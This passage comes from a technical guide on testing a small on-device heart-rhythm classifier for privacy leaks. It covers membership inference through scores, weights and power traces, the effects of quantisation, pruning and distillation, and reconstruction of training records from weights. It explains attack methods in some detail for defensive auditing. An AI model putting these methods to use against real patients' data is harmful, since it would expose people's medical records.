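where γ is a number the tester chooses, at least 1. If the product's model gives a patient's rhythm 0.90 and the shadow models average 0.30, the patient's ratio is 3. With γ = 1 and 2,000 comparison records, of which 1,980 have a ratio of 3 or less, the score is 0.99. At this setting, flagging scores of 0.99 and above should wrongly flag about 1% of non-members.

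With a single shadow model on CIFAR-10, RMIA reached an area under the curve of 0.69 and offline LiRA reached 0.53. This area is the chance that a test scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 254 shadow models, RMIA and full LiRA both reached 0.72. Zarifzadeh and colleagues still found RMIA stronger at very low false-positive rates, but Jebreel and Sánchez cite work in which LiRA found more members once it had enough shadow models. Shadow models of the example classifier take little compute to train, so the maker can run both tests on the same set and report the result that shows more leakage.

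### What the weights add

Someone with the weights can read the ten scores before the device rounds them or reduces them to a label. A test that uses the full scores already has this advantage. Researchers disagree on whether the weights reveal anything more.

Jebreel and Sánchez hold that a record's loss gives an attacker almost all the information needed to test whether it was in the training set. They point to earlier work in which a record's final loss was the best single predictor of membership and white-box attacks, which can also use the model's weights, did little better. The theoretical argument rests on the assumption that the chance of training ending at a particular set of weights depends only on the total loss over the training records. Adding a record then affects that chance only through the record's own loss, so nothing else in the weights helps the attacker.

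*Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) reports that Suri and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attack using a model's weights can outperform attacks based on its loss. This result applies to models trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method. The attack uses the Hessian, a table that describes the curvature of the loss for each pair of weights. During training, each record pushes the weights in some direction, and training tends to stop near a point where these pushes cancel out. If a record was in the training set, its push helped determine that point, and the Hessian helps estimate how different the weights would be without that record.

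The attack needs a lot of computation and the whole training set. An outsider rarely has the training set, but the maker does, and the computation is more manageable for a tiny model. The example classifier's Hessian has 43,328² ≈ 1.88 billion entries, or 7.5 GB at four bytes each, which fits in a workstation's memory. The Hessian of a network with ten million weights would take 400 TB.

Gradients offer a way to use the weights with less computation. Preen and Smith cite a 2019 study by Nasr and colleagues, who found that gradients, especially from later layers, reveal more about membership than a model's outputs do. The maker can record the loss and the size of the gradient in each of the four layers, then train a small classifier on these five numbers from the shadow models. If this classifier finds clearly more members than LiRA, the loss alone was not enough to test this model for membership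 leaks. If this white-box test finds nothing extra, the maker has less reason to expect a hidden leak, although the result does not settle the general dispute.

### Membership from power use

The power attack by Sanjaya and Mishra works without the weights or the scores. They tested it on the 32-bit STM32F3 and the older 8-bit XMEGA, using images from four datasets, shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels. They also trained four shadow models on separate images and ran them on a chip of the same type, which gave them 16,000 power traces from known members and non-members.

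The researchers measured each image five times and averaged the traces to reduce noise. On the STM32F3 they kept only the last 0.19 milliseconds of each prediction, where the traces of members and non-members differed most. They then compressed each trace to 50 numbers and trained a separate attack classifier for each image class.

These are the results for fully connected networks with the same shape as the example classifier. The last column gives the share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate, and the four columns before it give areas under the curve:

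| Dataset | Accuracy on training / new images | Power, STM32F3 | Power, XMEGA | All scores | Label only | Members found from power, STM32F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100% / 92.2% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 99.9% / 83.2% | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 85.3% / 25.5% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 6.8% |
| CINIC-10 (photographs) | 93.9% / 19.0% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 19.7% |

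The highest figure comes from a badly overfitted model. An attacker who knows an image's true class could guess "member" whenever the model classifies it correctly. That rule was correct 86.9% of the time, compared with 83.1% for the power attack on the STM32F3. When Sanjaya and Mishra used only correctly classified images, the area under the curve for the power attack fell from 0.91 to 0.69. Some leakage remains, but most of the attack's success came from detecting the model's mistakes.

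Against the more realistic digit classifier, the attack on the STM32F3 identified 28 of the 2,000 members at a 1% false-positive rate. Guessing would identify about 20, so the difference could easily be chance. The area under the ROC curve was 0.62, which shows that the traces contain some information about membership, but the attack can identify hardly any members with confidence.

A smaller training set also makes membership easier to detect. On the STM32F3, the area under the curve was 0.79 for a model trained on 200 digit images and 0.57 for one trained on 5,000. A model trained on data from only a few hundred patients is therefore likely to leak more about membership than the 2,000-image model.

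The attacker still needs the record's true class, the network's layout, a matching chip and similar data, though not necessarily from the same source. An attack trained on CIFAR-10 still scored 0.86 against the CINIC-10 model. Sanjaya and Mishra sent each image directly to the chip, but a wearable's electrodes would be an obstacle, as with the timing attack.

Hiding the final step, in which the chip picks the highest score, would not stop the attack. With that part of the trace removed, the area stayed at 0.91 for the fully connected CINIC-10 model but fell from 0.75 to 0.67 for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

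In all 16 combinations of dataset, network type and chip, an attack using the model's full scores had a larger area under the ROC curve than the power attack. A maker that tests with full scores and many shadow models therefore has little need to build a rig for measuring power to find out whether its model reveals which records it was trained on.

Sanjaya and Mishra review other attacks that infer membership from running time, delays from a chip's power-saving circuits, and activity counters in graphics chips. The attack that used Android's energy readings relied on models that stop early or skip parts of the network for some inputs, which makes energy use depend on membership. The example classifier always runs every layer, so its timing should vary little. If a product's model does stop early or skip layers, the maker should check whether running time alone separates members from non-members.

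### What a positive result proves

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false accusations if few of the candidates are members. The chance that a flagged person really is a member, called the precision, is

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where π is the share of candidates who are members, TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR is the false-positive rate.

The CINIC-10 attack found 19.65% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. If half the candidates are members, its precision is 0.09825 / (0.09825 + 0.005) ≈ 95%. But suppose an insurer tests two million customers, including the 2,000 patients in the training set. The attack would correctly flag 393 of those patients and wrongly flag 19,980 other customers, for a precision of about 2%. For half the flags to be correct at the same true-positive rate, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.02%.

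A test with 2% precision can still harm people. A flagged customer is about 20 times more likely to be a patient than one picked at random, and an insurer might investigate or refuse everyone flagged. Other information can also narrow the candidates. If the insurer already knows which 200 customers visited the clinic, and half of them joined the study, the 95% figure applies. The maker should report precision for several plausible groups of candidates.

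### Which patients are exposed

Overall rates don't show which patients are at risk. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*, calculate an advantage for each record across many models:

advantage = share of models trained on the record that the test flags − share of models trained without it that the test flags.

The maker can calculate the advantage by treating each shadow model in turn as the target. If the test flags a patient in 90 of the 128 models that trained on that patient and in 3 of the 128 that did not, the advantage is 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68. Chen and colleagues found that hard-to-learn records were more vulnerable, and that the early part of training largely determined which records would be highly vulnerable at the end. Checking only the last stages of training may therefore be too late to protect these patients.

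The list of exposed patients is less stable than the overall rates. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated LiRA at a false-positive rate of 0.001%, changing only the random seed. About half of the records flagged in either of two runs were flagged in both, but only 7.6% of those flagged in any of 12 runs were flagged in all 12. Rankings were steadier, and most records that dropped out of the top 1% fell only slightly below it. The maker should therefore rank its patients over several runs and examine perhaps the top 100, not just the 20 in the top 1%.

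### How a test can mislead

Average accuracy can hide a serious leak. Carlini and colleagues compare two attacks with the same average accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses for the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for everybody. Among the 2,000 patients, the first attack would identify two people with certainty, and the second would identify nobody with certainty. The area under the curve has the same weakness. For the digit classifier, the label-only attack had the smallest area in the table, 0.53, but at a 1% false-positive rate it found 3.1% of members, twice as many as the attack with full scores. The label-only attack used 256 reference models to adjust for each record, while the attack with full scores used four shadow models without adjusting for each record.

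If members and non-members come from different sources, the test may detect the source instead of membership. Hospital traces and traces from a public database can differ in electrodes, filters or electrical hum. Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that a simple loss attack had a large area under the ROC curve when the non-members came from another dataset, because the model was less confident about unfamiliar images. The maker can check for this by running the test on a model trained on neither group. The area should then be close to 0.5 unless the groups differ in something other than membership.

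The maker should test the converted model, because that is the one users receive, and should convert every shadow model in the same way.

Too few shadow models make the test weak, and a weak test that finds nothing doesn't show that the model is safe. Carlini and colleagues saw little gain beyond 64 models, but LiRA became much less effective below that number. With fewer than 64, estimating one variance for all records works better than estimating a separate one for each.

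Choosing the threshold on the product model's own members and non-members makes the attack look too reliable. When Jebreel and Sánchez did this at a target false-positive rate of 0.001%, every flagged record was a member. With thresholds from shadow models, precision for a CIFAR-10 model trained to limit overfitting averaged 91% when one candidate in ten was a member and 67% when one in a hundred was.

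A small test set also limits what the maker can claim. If the test flags none of 2,000 non-members, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, there could be about 3,000 false accusations among two million customers.

### Cheap indicators

Some makers have many candidate models or lack the resources to train shadow models. Preen and Smith looked for warning signs of leakage in the weights alone, an approach that requires no data. They trained 44 fully connected networks on each of two datasets, one of photographs and one of tabular data, and measured each network's leakage with LiRA and 64 shadow models.

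One indicator is a layer's stable rank, which describes how evenly the layer spreads its response over different directions. It is the sum of the layer's squared weights divided by the square of its largest singular value (the most the layer can stretch an input). The sum of the squared weights equals the sum of the squared singular values, so a layer with singular values of 3, 2 and 1 has a stable rank of (9 + 4 + 1) / 9 ≈ 1.6. If all three singular values are 2, the stable rank is 3.

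Networks with a higher stable rank tended to leak more overall. The correlation between stable rank and LiRA's area under the curve was 0.87 for photographs and 0.60 for tables, where 1 would mean that both measures put the networks in the same order. The gap between accuracy on training records and accuracy on new ones correlated less strongly with leakage, at about 0.67 and 0.54. Much of the link between stable rank and leakage may reflect size, since larger layers naturally have a higher stable rank.

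Stable rank did not predict the more important figure, the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with correlations of 0.02 for photographs and −0.44 for tables. A second indicator, the log α-norm, combines the size of the largest singular values with how quickly they tail off. It did better, with correlations of −0.55 for photographs and about −0.40 for tables, so lower values went with more leakage. These correlations are still too weak to show that a model is safe to release.

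The example classifier is also smaller than any network Preen and Smith tested. Their smallest had about 620,000 weights, some 14 times as many. The log α-norm depends on fitting a curve to a layer's singular values, and the example classifier's last layer has only ten.

If the maker has held-out records, it can also divide the average loss on new records by the average loss on training records. Jebreel and Sánchez compared two CIFAR-10 models that both classified about 94% of new images correctly. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 10.3% of the members of the model with a ratio of 71 and 2.7% of the members of the model with a ratio of 1.9. But a network trained on shopping records had a ratio of only 1.7, and LiRA found 4.5% of its members. A high ratio is therefore a good reason to reject a model early, but a low one doesn't replace the full test, which takes only a few hours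 for a model as small as the example classifier.

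## What quantisation, pruning and distillation do to membership leakage

In experiments, compressing a model has not reliably removed membership leaks. Models with 8-bit weights leak about as much as their 32-bit originals, despite storing only a quarter of the bits, and so do most 4-bit models. Pruning may discard most of the weights, but pruned models can leak either more or less than the originals, depending partly on how the maker retrains them. An attacker who holds both the original and a compressed copy can sometimes learn far more than from either one alone.

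### Rounding the weights

A rough calculation shows why 8-bit quantisation changes so little. Suppose the first-layer weights of the example classifier follow a bell curve and the largest is 0.635, four standard deviations from zero. If the inputs are about 1 in size, a unit's sum is typically about 2.5. Rounding the weights to 8 bits shifts that sum by about 0.02, or 1%, which hardly changes the model's confidence about any patient. Rounding to 4 bits shifts it by about 0.4, or 16%. With 2 bits, the same method leaves only the values −0.635, 0 and 0.635, and about 95% of the weights become zero, so the model loses much of what it learned about heart rhythms along with what it memorised about patients.

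The first results were more favourable to quantisation. Kowalski, Famili and Lao (2022), in *Towards Model Quantization on the Resilience Against Membership Inference Attacks*, trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on half of CIFAR-10 and flagged images on which the model was very confident. With a confidence threshold low enough to catch every member, 63% of the flagged images were members for the 32-bit model and 54% to 56% for the quantised models.

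Rounding probably wasn't the main cause of the 9-point drop in precision, because 7 of those points had already gone with 16-bit weights, which can each take 65,536 values. The 32-bit model was also more overfitted. It classified 75.7% of new images correctly, compared with about 85% for the quantised models, although all of them fitted the training images almost perfectly. An attacker who guessed "member" whenever the model was right would therefore score 62% against the 32-bit model and about 57% against the others. On Fashion-MNIST, precision fell by at most 3 points.

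In *Bits for Privacy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025) used the stronger LiRA attack with 64 shadow models and rounded the weights only after training. They conclude that lower precision can reduce leakage, but their 4-bit models leaked about as much as the originals. Leakage fell at 2 bits and at 1.58 bits (three possible values per weight, since log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58). On CIFAR-100, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 37.7% of the full-precision model's training examples. After rounding with AdaRound, it identified 22.0% at 2 bits and 0.3% at 1.58 bits, but at 1.58 bits the model's accuracy also fell from 70.2% to 62.4%.

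A weak attack makes these low-precision models look safer than they are. On TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, the offline version of LiRA identified almost none of the 2-bit models' training images, while the full version identified 9.8% to 13.1% of them with two of the quantisation methods. Results at 1.58 bits also varied from run to run. With BRECQ, the most accurate of the three methods, some CIFAR-100 models leaked far more than others.

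*Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Fu, Li and Wang, 2026) tested eight attacks on six quantisation methods and found virtually no change in attack success at 8 bits. Against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the RMIA attack was right 87.1% of the time at full precision. At 4 bits, it was right 81.4% to 87.0% of the time with five of the methods and 70.2% with the sixth, BSQ. BSQ also adds a training penalty that favours zero bits, so rounding may not be the only reason for its lower figure.

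These are the RMIA results for all four combinations of network and data, with ranges covering the six 4-bit methods:

| Network and data | Attack accuracy, full precision | Attack accuracy, 4 bits | Members found at 1% false positives, full precision | Members found at 1% false positives, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 87.1% | 70.2–87.0% | 51.8% | 18.4–50.7% |
| MobileNetV2, CINIC-10 | 77.8% | 53.4–65.8% | 7.8% | 4.4–6.6% |
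| Fully connected, hospital records | 71.9% | 70.6–71.9% | 10.8% | 8.5–10.4% |
| Fully connected, location records | 74.3% | 66.8–74.4% | 17.5% | 7.8–13.4% |

The choice of metric explains some of the disagreement. On the location records, one 4-bit method left attack accuracy at 74.4%, but the share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 17.5% to 12.0%. With MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, attack accuracy fell towards the 50% expected from guessing, but the attack still found four to seven times as many members as guessing would. The fully connected networks are much larger than the example classifier but the closest to it in type. At 4 bits, they leaked less but did not stop leaking.

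Fu and colleagues also found some evidence that a model's weights reveal more than its outputs. At a 1% false-positive rate, their better white-box attack, which uses the size of a gradient in the last layer, found 82.4% of the full-precision ResNet-18's members, compared with 51.8% for the output-based RMIA. It still found 69% to 81% after quantisation with five of the 4-bit methods. Its advantage over RMIA was much smaller for the fully connected networks.

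At 2 bits, most attacks fell to near chance, but so did the accuracy of several models. With two methods, ResNet-18 classified about 1% of its own training images correctly, no better than guessing among 100 classes. Zhang and colleagues had usable 2-bit models, the best of which lost only 0.4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100. A likely reason is that they rounded only the weights, while Fu and colleagues also rounded the values passed between layers. Results for 2-bit quantisation are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

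Overfitting accounts for part of the difference between networks. At 4 bits, the gap between training and test accuracy shrank for MobileNetV2 but barely changed for ResNet-18. Fu and colleagues argue that changes in the outputs explain the rest. The model's uncertainty about members and non-members became more similar for MobileNetV2 but stayed distinct for ResNet-18. This describes the difference more than it explains it, because most of the attacks work by telling those outputs apart. The maker can still use it as a quick check by plotting both groups' scores before and after quantisation.

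### What theory says about rounding

Aubinais, Formont and colleagues (2026), in *An Indicator of Membership Inference Security in Post-Training Quantized Models*, consider the strongest possible attack instead of testing particular ones. A quantised model has a finite number of possible weight settings. In their analysis, training in effect chooses the setting with the lowest average loss, and a patient's record leaves a trace only if it can help tip the choice towards another setting. Their indicator measures how hard that is:

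r = ½ × min [(difference in average loss)² / variance of the difference across records],

where the minimum runs over every alternative to the best setting.

Suppose the only alternative has an average loss 0.02 higher, and the difference has a variance of 0.04 across records. Then r = ½ × 0.0004 / 0.04 = 0.005. If the average losses differ by only 0.01, r falls to 0.00125. In theory, the best attack's advantage shrinks roughly as e^(−nr), where n is the number of training records. With 2,000 records, e^(−nr) is about 0.00005 in the first case and 0.08 in the second. The theorem applies only as training sets become very large, so Aubinais and colleagues use r to rank quantisation methods, not to certify a model.

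To estimate r, the maker quantises versions of the model saved during training and compares their losses on each record. About 15 training runs gave a fairly stable ranking in tests on artificial data. Aubinais and colleagues also tested small two-layer networks that predict properties of drug molecules. Quantising to 2 bits or more preserved performance but did not improve privacy. At 1.58 bits, the indicator improved but performance fell by roughly 10%.

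Rounding alone can't help the strongest attacker. Anyone who has the 32-bit weights can round them, so the 8-bit file contains no new information about the training records. A weaker attack may still do slightly better on the rounded model. This argument fails if compression uses the training records again, as quantisation-aware training does when it adjusts the weights while simulating the rounding. Some post-training methods also use a few records to decide how to round, and Zhang and colleagues used 1,024 training images for this.

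### Pruning and retraining

Pruning reduces a model's capacity to store details about individual patients, but it also makes the model less accurate. Developers therefore usually retrain a pruned model on the original records, which can fit the remaining weights more closely to the same patients. *GECKO* (2020) reports both effects in tests on clothing images, location records and shopping records. Pruning alone lowered both the success of membership inference and test accuracy. Retraining after light pruning restored accuracy but made the attack more successful than it had been against the unpruned model.

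Yuan and Zhang (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning*, tested 255 pruned models with 50% to 90% of the weights removed. They measured the confidence gap, which is the average probability a model gives the correct class on training records minus the same average on new records. If retraining raises the first average from 0.95 to 0.97 and lowers the second from 0.80 to 0.78, the gap grows from 0.15 to 0.19, and training records become easier to recognise. The gap grew in most settings, and most pruned models were easier to attack than originals of similar accuracy.

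That comparison probably overstates the increase, because Yuan and Zhang attacked the pruned models with their own stronger method, SAMIA, and the originals with a simple confidence threshold. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CompLeak*, ran the same attacks on both original and pruned models. They pruned VGG16, another image classifier, and retrained it on all of its training images. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, RMIA identified 3.4% of members in the original model, 3.4% after 60% of the weights were removed, and 2.3% after 90% were removed. SAMIA's success rate didn't clearly rise with pruning either.

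Retraining a pruned model can increase leakage, but it doesn't always. Repeated pruning may carry more risk because the model is retrained on the data after each round. *Defending Against Membership Inference Attacks on Iteratively Pruned Deep Neural Networks* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that iterative pruning significantly increases memorisation.

The choice of retraining records also affects who is exposed. When Li and colleagues retrained a pruned model on only 10% of its training images, one attack had an area under the curve of 0.66 for those images and 0.60 for the rest. A maker that retrains on the records of 200 of its 2,000 patients to save time may shift some of the risk onto those 200. Li and colleagues suggest retraining on a separate dataset, but the people in that dataset then become members too.

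### Distillation

Li and colleagues did not test distillation, and the other experiments on quantisation and pruning don't show how much it leaks. Still, the way a student model could reveal its teacher's training data is clear enough to test. If the maker trains the student on the teacher's 2,000 patient records, an attacker can test the student for membership as they would any other model.

A student trained on other people's traces can also carry information about the original patients, through the teacher's scores. Suppose the teacher memorised the trace of one patient with a rare rhythm. When a stranger's trace resembles that patient's, the teacher gives the rare rhythm a probability of 0.60, whereas a teacher trained without the patient would give 0.10. The student learns to reproduce the 0.60, and may then give the rare rhythm a high probability on the patient's own trace, which it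 has never seen.

Like a functional copy, a student trained only on the teacher's answers and other people's records can't reveal more about the original patients than the teacher does. It will probably reveal less about a patient whose trace resembles none of the traces used for distillation. The maker can measure the remaining leakage by training shadow teachers with and without each patient, distilling a student from each, and running LiRA on the students' scores for the original patients. The maker needs a separate test for leakage about the people whose traces were used to train the student.

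### When an attacker has several versions

A company might put the original model in a phone app and a compressed copy in a wearable, or replace the wearable's model in an update. An attacker who has both versions can compare them. Suppose the original gives the correct heart rhythm a probability of 0.97 for both a patient in the training set and a stranger. After pruning and retraining, the probability falls to 0.90 for the patient and 0.96 for the stranger. Many people might get 0.90 from the second model, so the attacker can infer little from that score alone, but may be able to tell who was in the training set from the size of the drop.

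Li and colleagues tested this by compressing a shadow model in the same way as the target and running known members and non-members through both versions. A random forest then learned to recognise members from the paired scores. For VGG16, the results were:

| What the attacker can query | Area under the curve | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Original alone (RMIA) | 0.737 | 3.4% |
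| 8-bit model alone (RMIA) | 0.729 | 3.2% |
| Model with 70% of weights pruned, alone (RMIA) | 0.733 | 3.1% |
| Original and pruned model | 0.928 | 42.1% |
| Original and 8-bit model | 0.983 | 81.0% |
| Original and eight compressed models | 0.999 | 95.7% |
| Eight compressed models without the original | 0.806 | 8.8% |

Some of the gain in attack accuracy comes from having a second model trained on the same data. Li and colleagues tested this by pairing the original with uncompressed models trained with different settings. The best attack on such a pair was right 72.7% of the time, compared with 91.1% for the original and its 8-bit version, so compression added a good deal.

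The 8-bit VGG16 had gone through quantisation-aware training, which uses the training records again. Li and colleagues also tested the language models BERT and GPT-2, which they had trained to classify text and then rounded without retraining. Attacking the original and rounded versions together worked no better than the strongest attack on the original alone. A maker that must ship a model at two precisions should therefore produce the smaller version by rounding without retraining, if it is accurate enough.

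Models for different tasks can also add to one another's leaks if they share training data, as when a rhythm classifier and a sleep monitor are trained on the same patients. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* that the best attack can't get weaker when another model becomes available, since the attacker can always ignore it. If the models' leaks are independent, the evidence multiplies, so two models that each make membership three times as likely make it nine times as likely together. In one of their experiments, the area under the curve rose from 0.656 with three models to 0.782 with six.

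Related models usually leak overlapping information, which reduces the gain. For k models that leak equally and whose leaks have a correlation of ρ, the formula given by Huang and colleagues for the amplification simplifies to

α = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For three models, a correlation of 0.5 gives α = 3 / 2 = 1.5, and a correlation of 0.9 gives only 1.07. Successive updates of one model may be this similar, but the maker shouldn't rely on the formula for such updates, because Huang and colleagues studied models for different tasks and the *CompLeak* attack exploits the differences between closely related versions.

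### Testing the file that ships

Because compression can increase or reduce membership leakage, the assessor should test the exact file that ships. Each shadow model must go through the same pruning, retraining and quantisation as the shipped model, and any step that uses training records must use that shadow model's own. If pruning and retraining double the training time to two minutes per model, 256 shadow models will take about eight and a half hours.

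The assessor should also list every other model trained on the same patients that outsiders can obtain, including old updates. The test should combine the scores from all versions of the same classifier, because versions that pass individually can fail together. If the maker later compresses the model further for a cheaper chip, it should test the new file both alone and together with the versions customers already have.

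## Testing whether training records can be rebuilt from the weights

A membership test only works on a record the attacker already has, whereas reconstruction produces the record itself, so it could expose a heart trace that nobody outside the clinic has seen. The maker should test for reconstruction separately and not confuse it with model inversion.

Model inversion starts from 256 random readings and changes them step by step to raise the model's score for one class. The result is a typical trace for that class, which need not match any real patient's. *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes newer versions that use a generator, a network trained on similar data to produce realistic examples. A generator makes the output look more like a real record, but not necessarily like one from the training set. The main exception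 is a class with only one person in it, such as a user of a face-recognition system or the only patient with a rare rhythm, because a typical example of that class may look much like that person's data.

### The equation behind reconstruction

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, found a way to recover individual records. Take a network that sorts records into two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and gives a record x the score Φ(θ; x), where θ stands for all the weights. Once the network classifies every training record correctly, further training mostly makes the scores larger. In theory, the proportions between the weights then settle towards a solution (strictly, a stationary point) of this problem:

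minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ Φ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training record i.

The solution has small weights that still keep every record at least a fixed distance, the margin, from the wrong class. A record with a score of 5 would stay on the right side if the weights changed slightly, so it has no influence on the solution. Only the records exactly on the margin matter, which gives the equation

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ).

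Here ∇Φ is the gradient, which lists how much the record's score changes with each weight. The multiplier λᵢ is never negative and is zero for every record away from the margin.

The equation is easiest to interpret for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If a record switches a unit on, the gradient for that unit's input weights is the record multiplied by the unit's output weight; otherwise, the gradient is zero. The unit's input weights are therefore a weighted sum of the margin records that switch it on. If only one patient's trace switches the unit on, the weights are a scaled copy of that trace.

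An attacker knows θ but not the records. The attacker guesses a set of records and multipliers and calculates how far they are from satisfying the equation:

gap = ‖θ − Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)‖².

Gradient descent then adjusts the guessed readings rather than the weights to shrink the gap. Haim and colleagues added penalties for negative multipliers and for pixel values outside the valid range. They used twice as many guessed records as real ones, because spare guesses can take a multiplier of zero. An attacker therefore needs to know only an upper limit on the number of real records.

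For classifiers with more than two classes, *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) replaces the score with the correct class's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes. If the correct rhythm scores 7 and the highest-scoring wrong one scores 5, the difference is 2, and the method uses the gradient of that difference.

### Results on images

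Haim and colleagues attacked networks trained on 50 to 1,000 images, mostly with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. From networks trained on 500 images, they recovered dozens of images that, apart from some noise, closely matched training images. The networks correctly classified 88% of new digits and 77.6% of new photographs. The attack recovered many more images than were visible in the weights themselves, where only three or four first-layer units resembled a training image.

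Training was unusual in that it ran for a million passes over the data, used all the images at every step, and began with very small first-layer weights. But reconstructions were about as good after 10,000 passes, and the attack also worked on a network trained on small batches. Ordinary starting weights made the reconstructions worse, but Buzaglo and colleagues countered this with weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small. Weight decay moved more records onto the margin, where the attack can recover them.

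Having more classes also helped the attacker. A ten-class network trained on 500 photographs yielded more good reconstructions than a two-class one. However, the ten-class network classified only 32% of new photographs correctly, so it is a poor guide to a working product. The attack did less well on a larger training set. Buzaglo and colleagues recovered only a few dozen good images from a network trained on 5,000 photographs in 100 classes.

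An outsider could do less than these results suggest. For each network, Haim and colleagues ran the attack 100 times with different settings, which gave 100,000 guesses for a network trained on 500 images. They picked the guesses closest to real training images, which the maker could also do but an attacker without those images could not. Each run took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, and the example classifier is much smaller than these networks.

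### Counting equations and unknowns

The equation must hold for every weight, so the example classifier provides 43,328 equations. The training set has 2,000 records of 256 readings each, or 512,000 unknowns. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Reconstruction* that recovery is impossible in general when the unknowns outnumber the equations. By this count, the weights could determine at most 43,328 / 256 ≈ 169 complete records, or 168 if each record's multiplier counts as another unknown. They could determine all 2,000 only if about 21 numbers could describe each record.

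*A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (Iurada, Bombari and colleagues, 2025) tested this threshold on 100 photographs of 3,072 values each. The main model has a random first layer, and only its second layer is trained. It could fit all the labels with about 100 trainable weights, but reconstruction became possible only at around 307,200 (100 × 3,072). With ten times that number, the researchers recovered every photograph. The example classifier has 22 times as many weights as labels, but only a twelfth of the number needed to reconstruct all the readings.

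This count can protect the training set as a whole and still leave some patients exposed. Only records on the margin enter the equation, and if there are 100 of them, the unknowns number 100 × 257 = 25,700, well below 43,328. Those 100 are likely to be the patients who are hardest to classify, often because their condition is unusual. To estimate how many records are on the margin, the maker can subtract the highest wrong score from the correct class's score for each training record and count the records near the minimum. A small training set also removes the protection, since 150 patients would give only 38,550 unknowns even if all of them were on the margin.

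Having enough equations does not guarantee that the attack works. The network trained on 5,000 photographs had about 132 million weights for 15.4 million unknowns. Shen and colleagues prove that a linear network reveals only a weighted sum of its records, which many different training sets share. They also prove that some networks uniquely determine the margin records, but those networks raise their units' sums to the third power or higher instead of using ReLU. For 256 readings, the cubic version of the proof requires at least 32,896 hidden units, but the example classifier's first layer has 128.

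### Signals that need fewer numbers

Sensor readings are rarely independent, so counting 512,000 unknowns overstates the attacker's task. In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) consider records built by mixing a limited number of basic shapes. They prove that, for networks with a random first layer, the width needed for reconstruction depends on the number of shapes rather than the number of readings.

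An attacker can learn the shapes from the weights. Each training step changes the first-layer weights by a sum of multiples of the training records, so the total change is also a mixture of those records. The attacker finds the shapes from the main directions of this change, then searches only for the amount of each shape in each record. Tansley and colleagues tested this on 100 artificial records of 60 values, built from 30 shapes. Searching for the amounts required a network only about half as wide as searching for all 60 values.

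If 20 shapes were enough to describe the heart traces, the 2,000 patients would add 2,000 × (20 + 1) = 42,000 unknowns. That is slightly fewer than the 43,328 equations, so the count would no longer rule out recovering every patient's trace. However, Iurada and colleagues needed far more weights than the minimum for clear results. The maker can find the number of shapes with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the shapes accounting for most of the variation. The relevant number is the fewest shapes that can reproduce a trace well enough to identify a patient or show a diagnosis.

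To measure the change in the weights, the attacker must know their starting values. If the maker started from random numbers and kept them secret, the attacker has only the final weights. If the maker adapted a public model, anyone can download the starting weights and subtract them from the final ones.

### Eight-bit rounding

Rounding to 8 bits makes the equation slightly less exact. With the scale of 0.005 used earlier, the rounding error is typically 0.0014 per weight. Across 43,328 weights, the square root of the summed squares is about 0.3 for the errors and 33 for the weights, so the equation is off by roughly 1%. A normally trained network doesn't satisfy it exactly even before rounding.

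Rounding may give more protection when the attacker works from a public starting model. If adapting the model moved a typical weight by only 0.001, the rounding error is larger than the change the attacker is measuring, but if it moved the weight by 0.02, most of the change survives rounding. The image experiments don't show how much this matters, so the maker should run the attack on both the 32-bit and the 8-bit weights.

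### False training sets that fit equally well

A small gap doesn't prove that the guessed records are real. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky et al., 2025) shows how to turn a true training set into false ones that satisfy the equation just as well. Suppose two patients with the same diagnosis switch on the same units, have equal multipliers, and have readings of 10 and 20 at some point in the trace. One invented patient with a reading of 15 and twice the multiplier contributes as much to the sum as the two real ones together. The attacker can also split one patient into two whose readings average to the original.

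Refael and colleagues prove that if a network has one hidden layer and its training records leave some direction unused, there are infinitely many false sets of records, some arbitrarily far from the real ones. For example, if the last reading is 0 in every trace, an attack could replace one patient with two whose last readings are 1,000 and −1,000. That reading does not affect the network's output, and the two values cancel in the sum.

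Anyone who knows that readings run from 0 to 255 would reject those two patients. Researchers call such knowledge a prior, and Refael and colleagues found that the attack depends heavily on it. They shifted all the training photographs by a constant the attacker did not know. After a small shift, the results showed only vague traces of real images, and after a large one, the attack failed. Many of the reconstructions looked like averages of several photographs, as the theory predicts.

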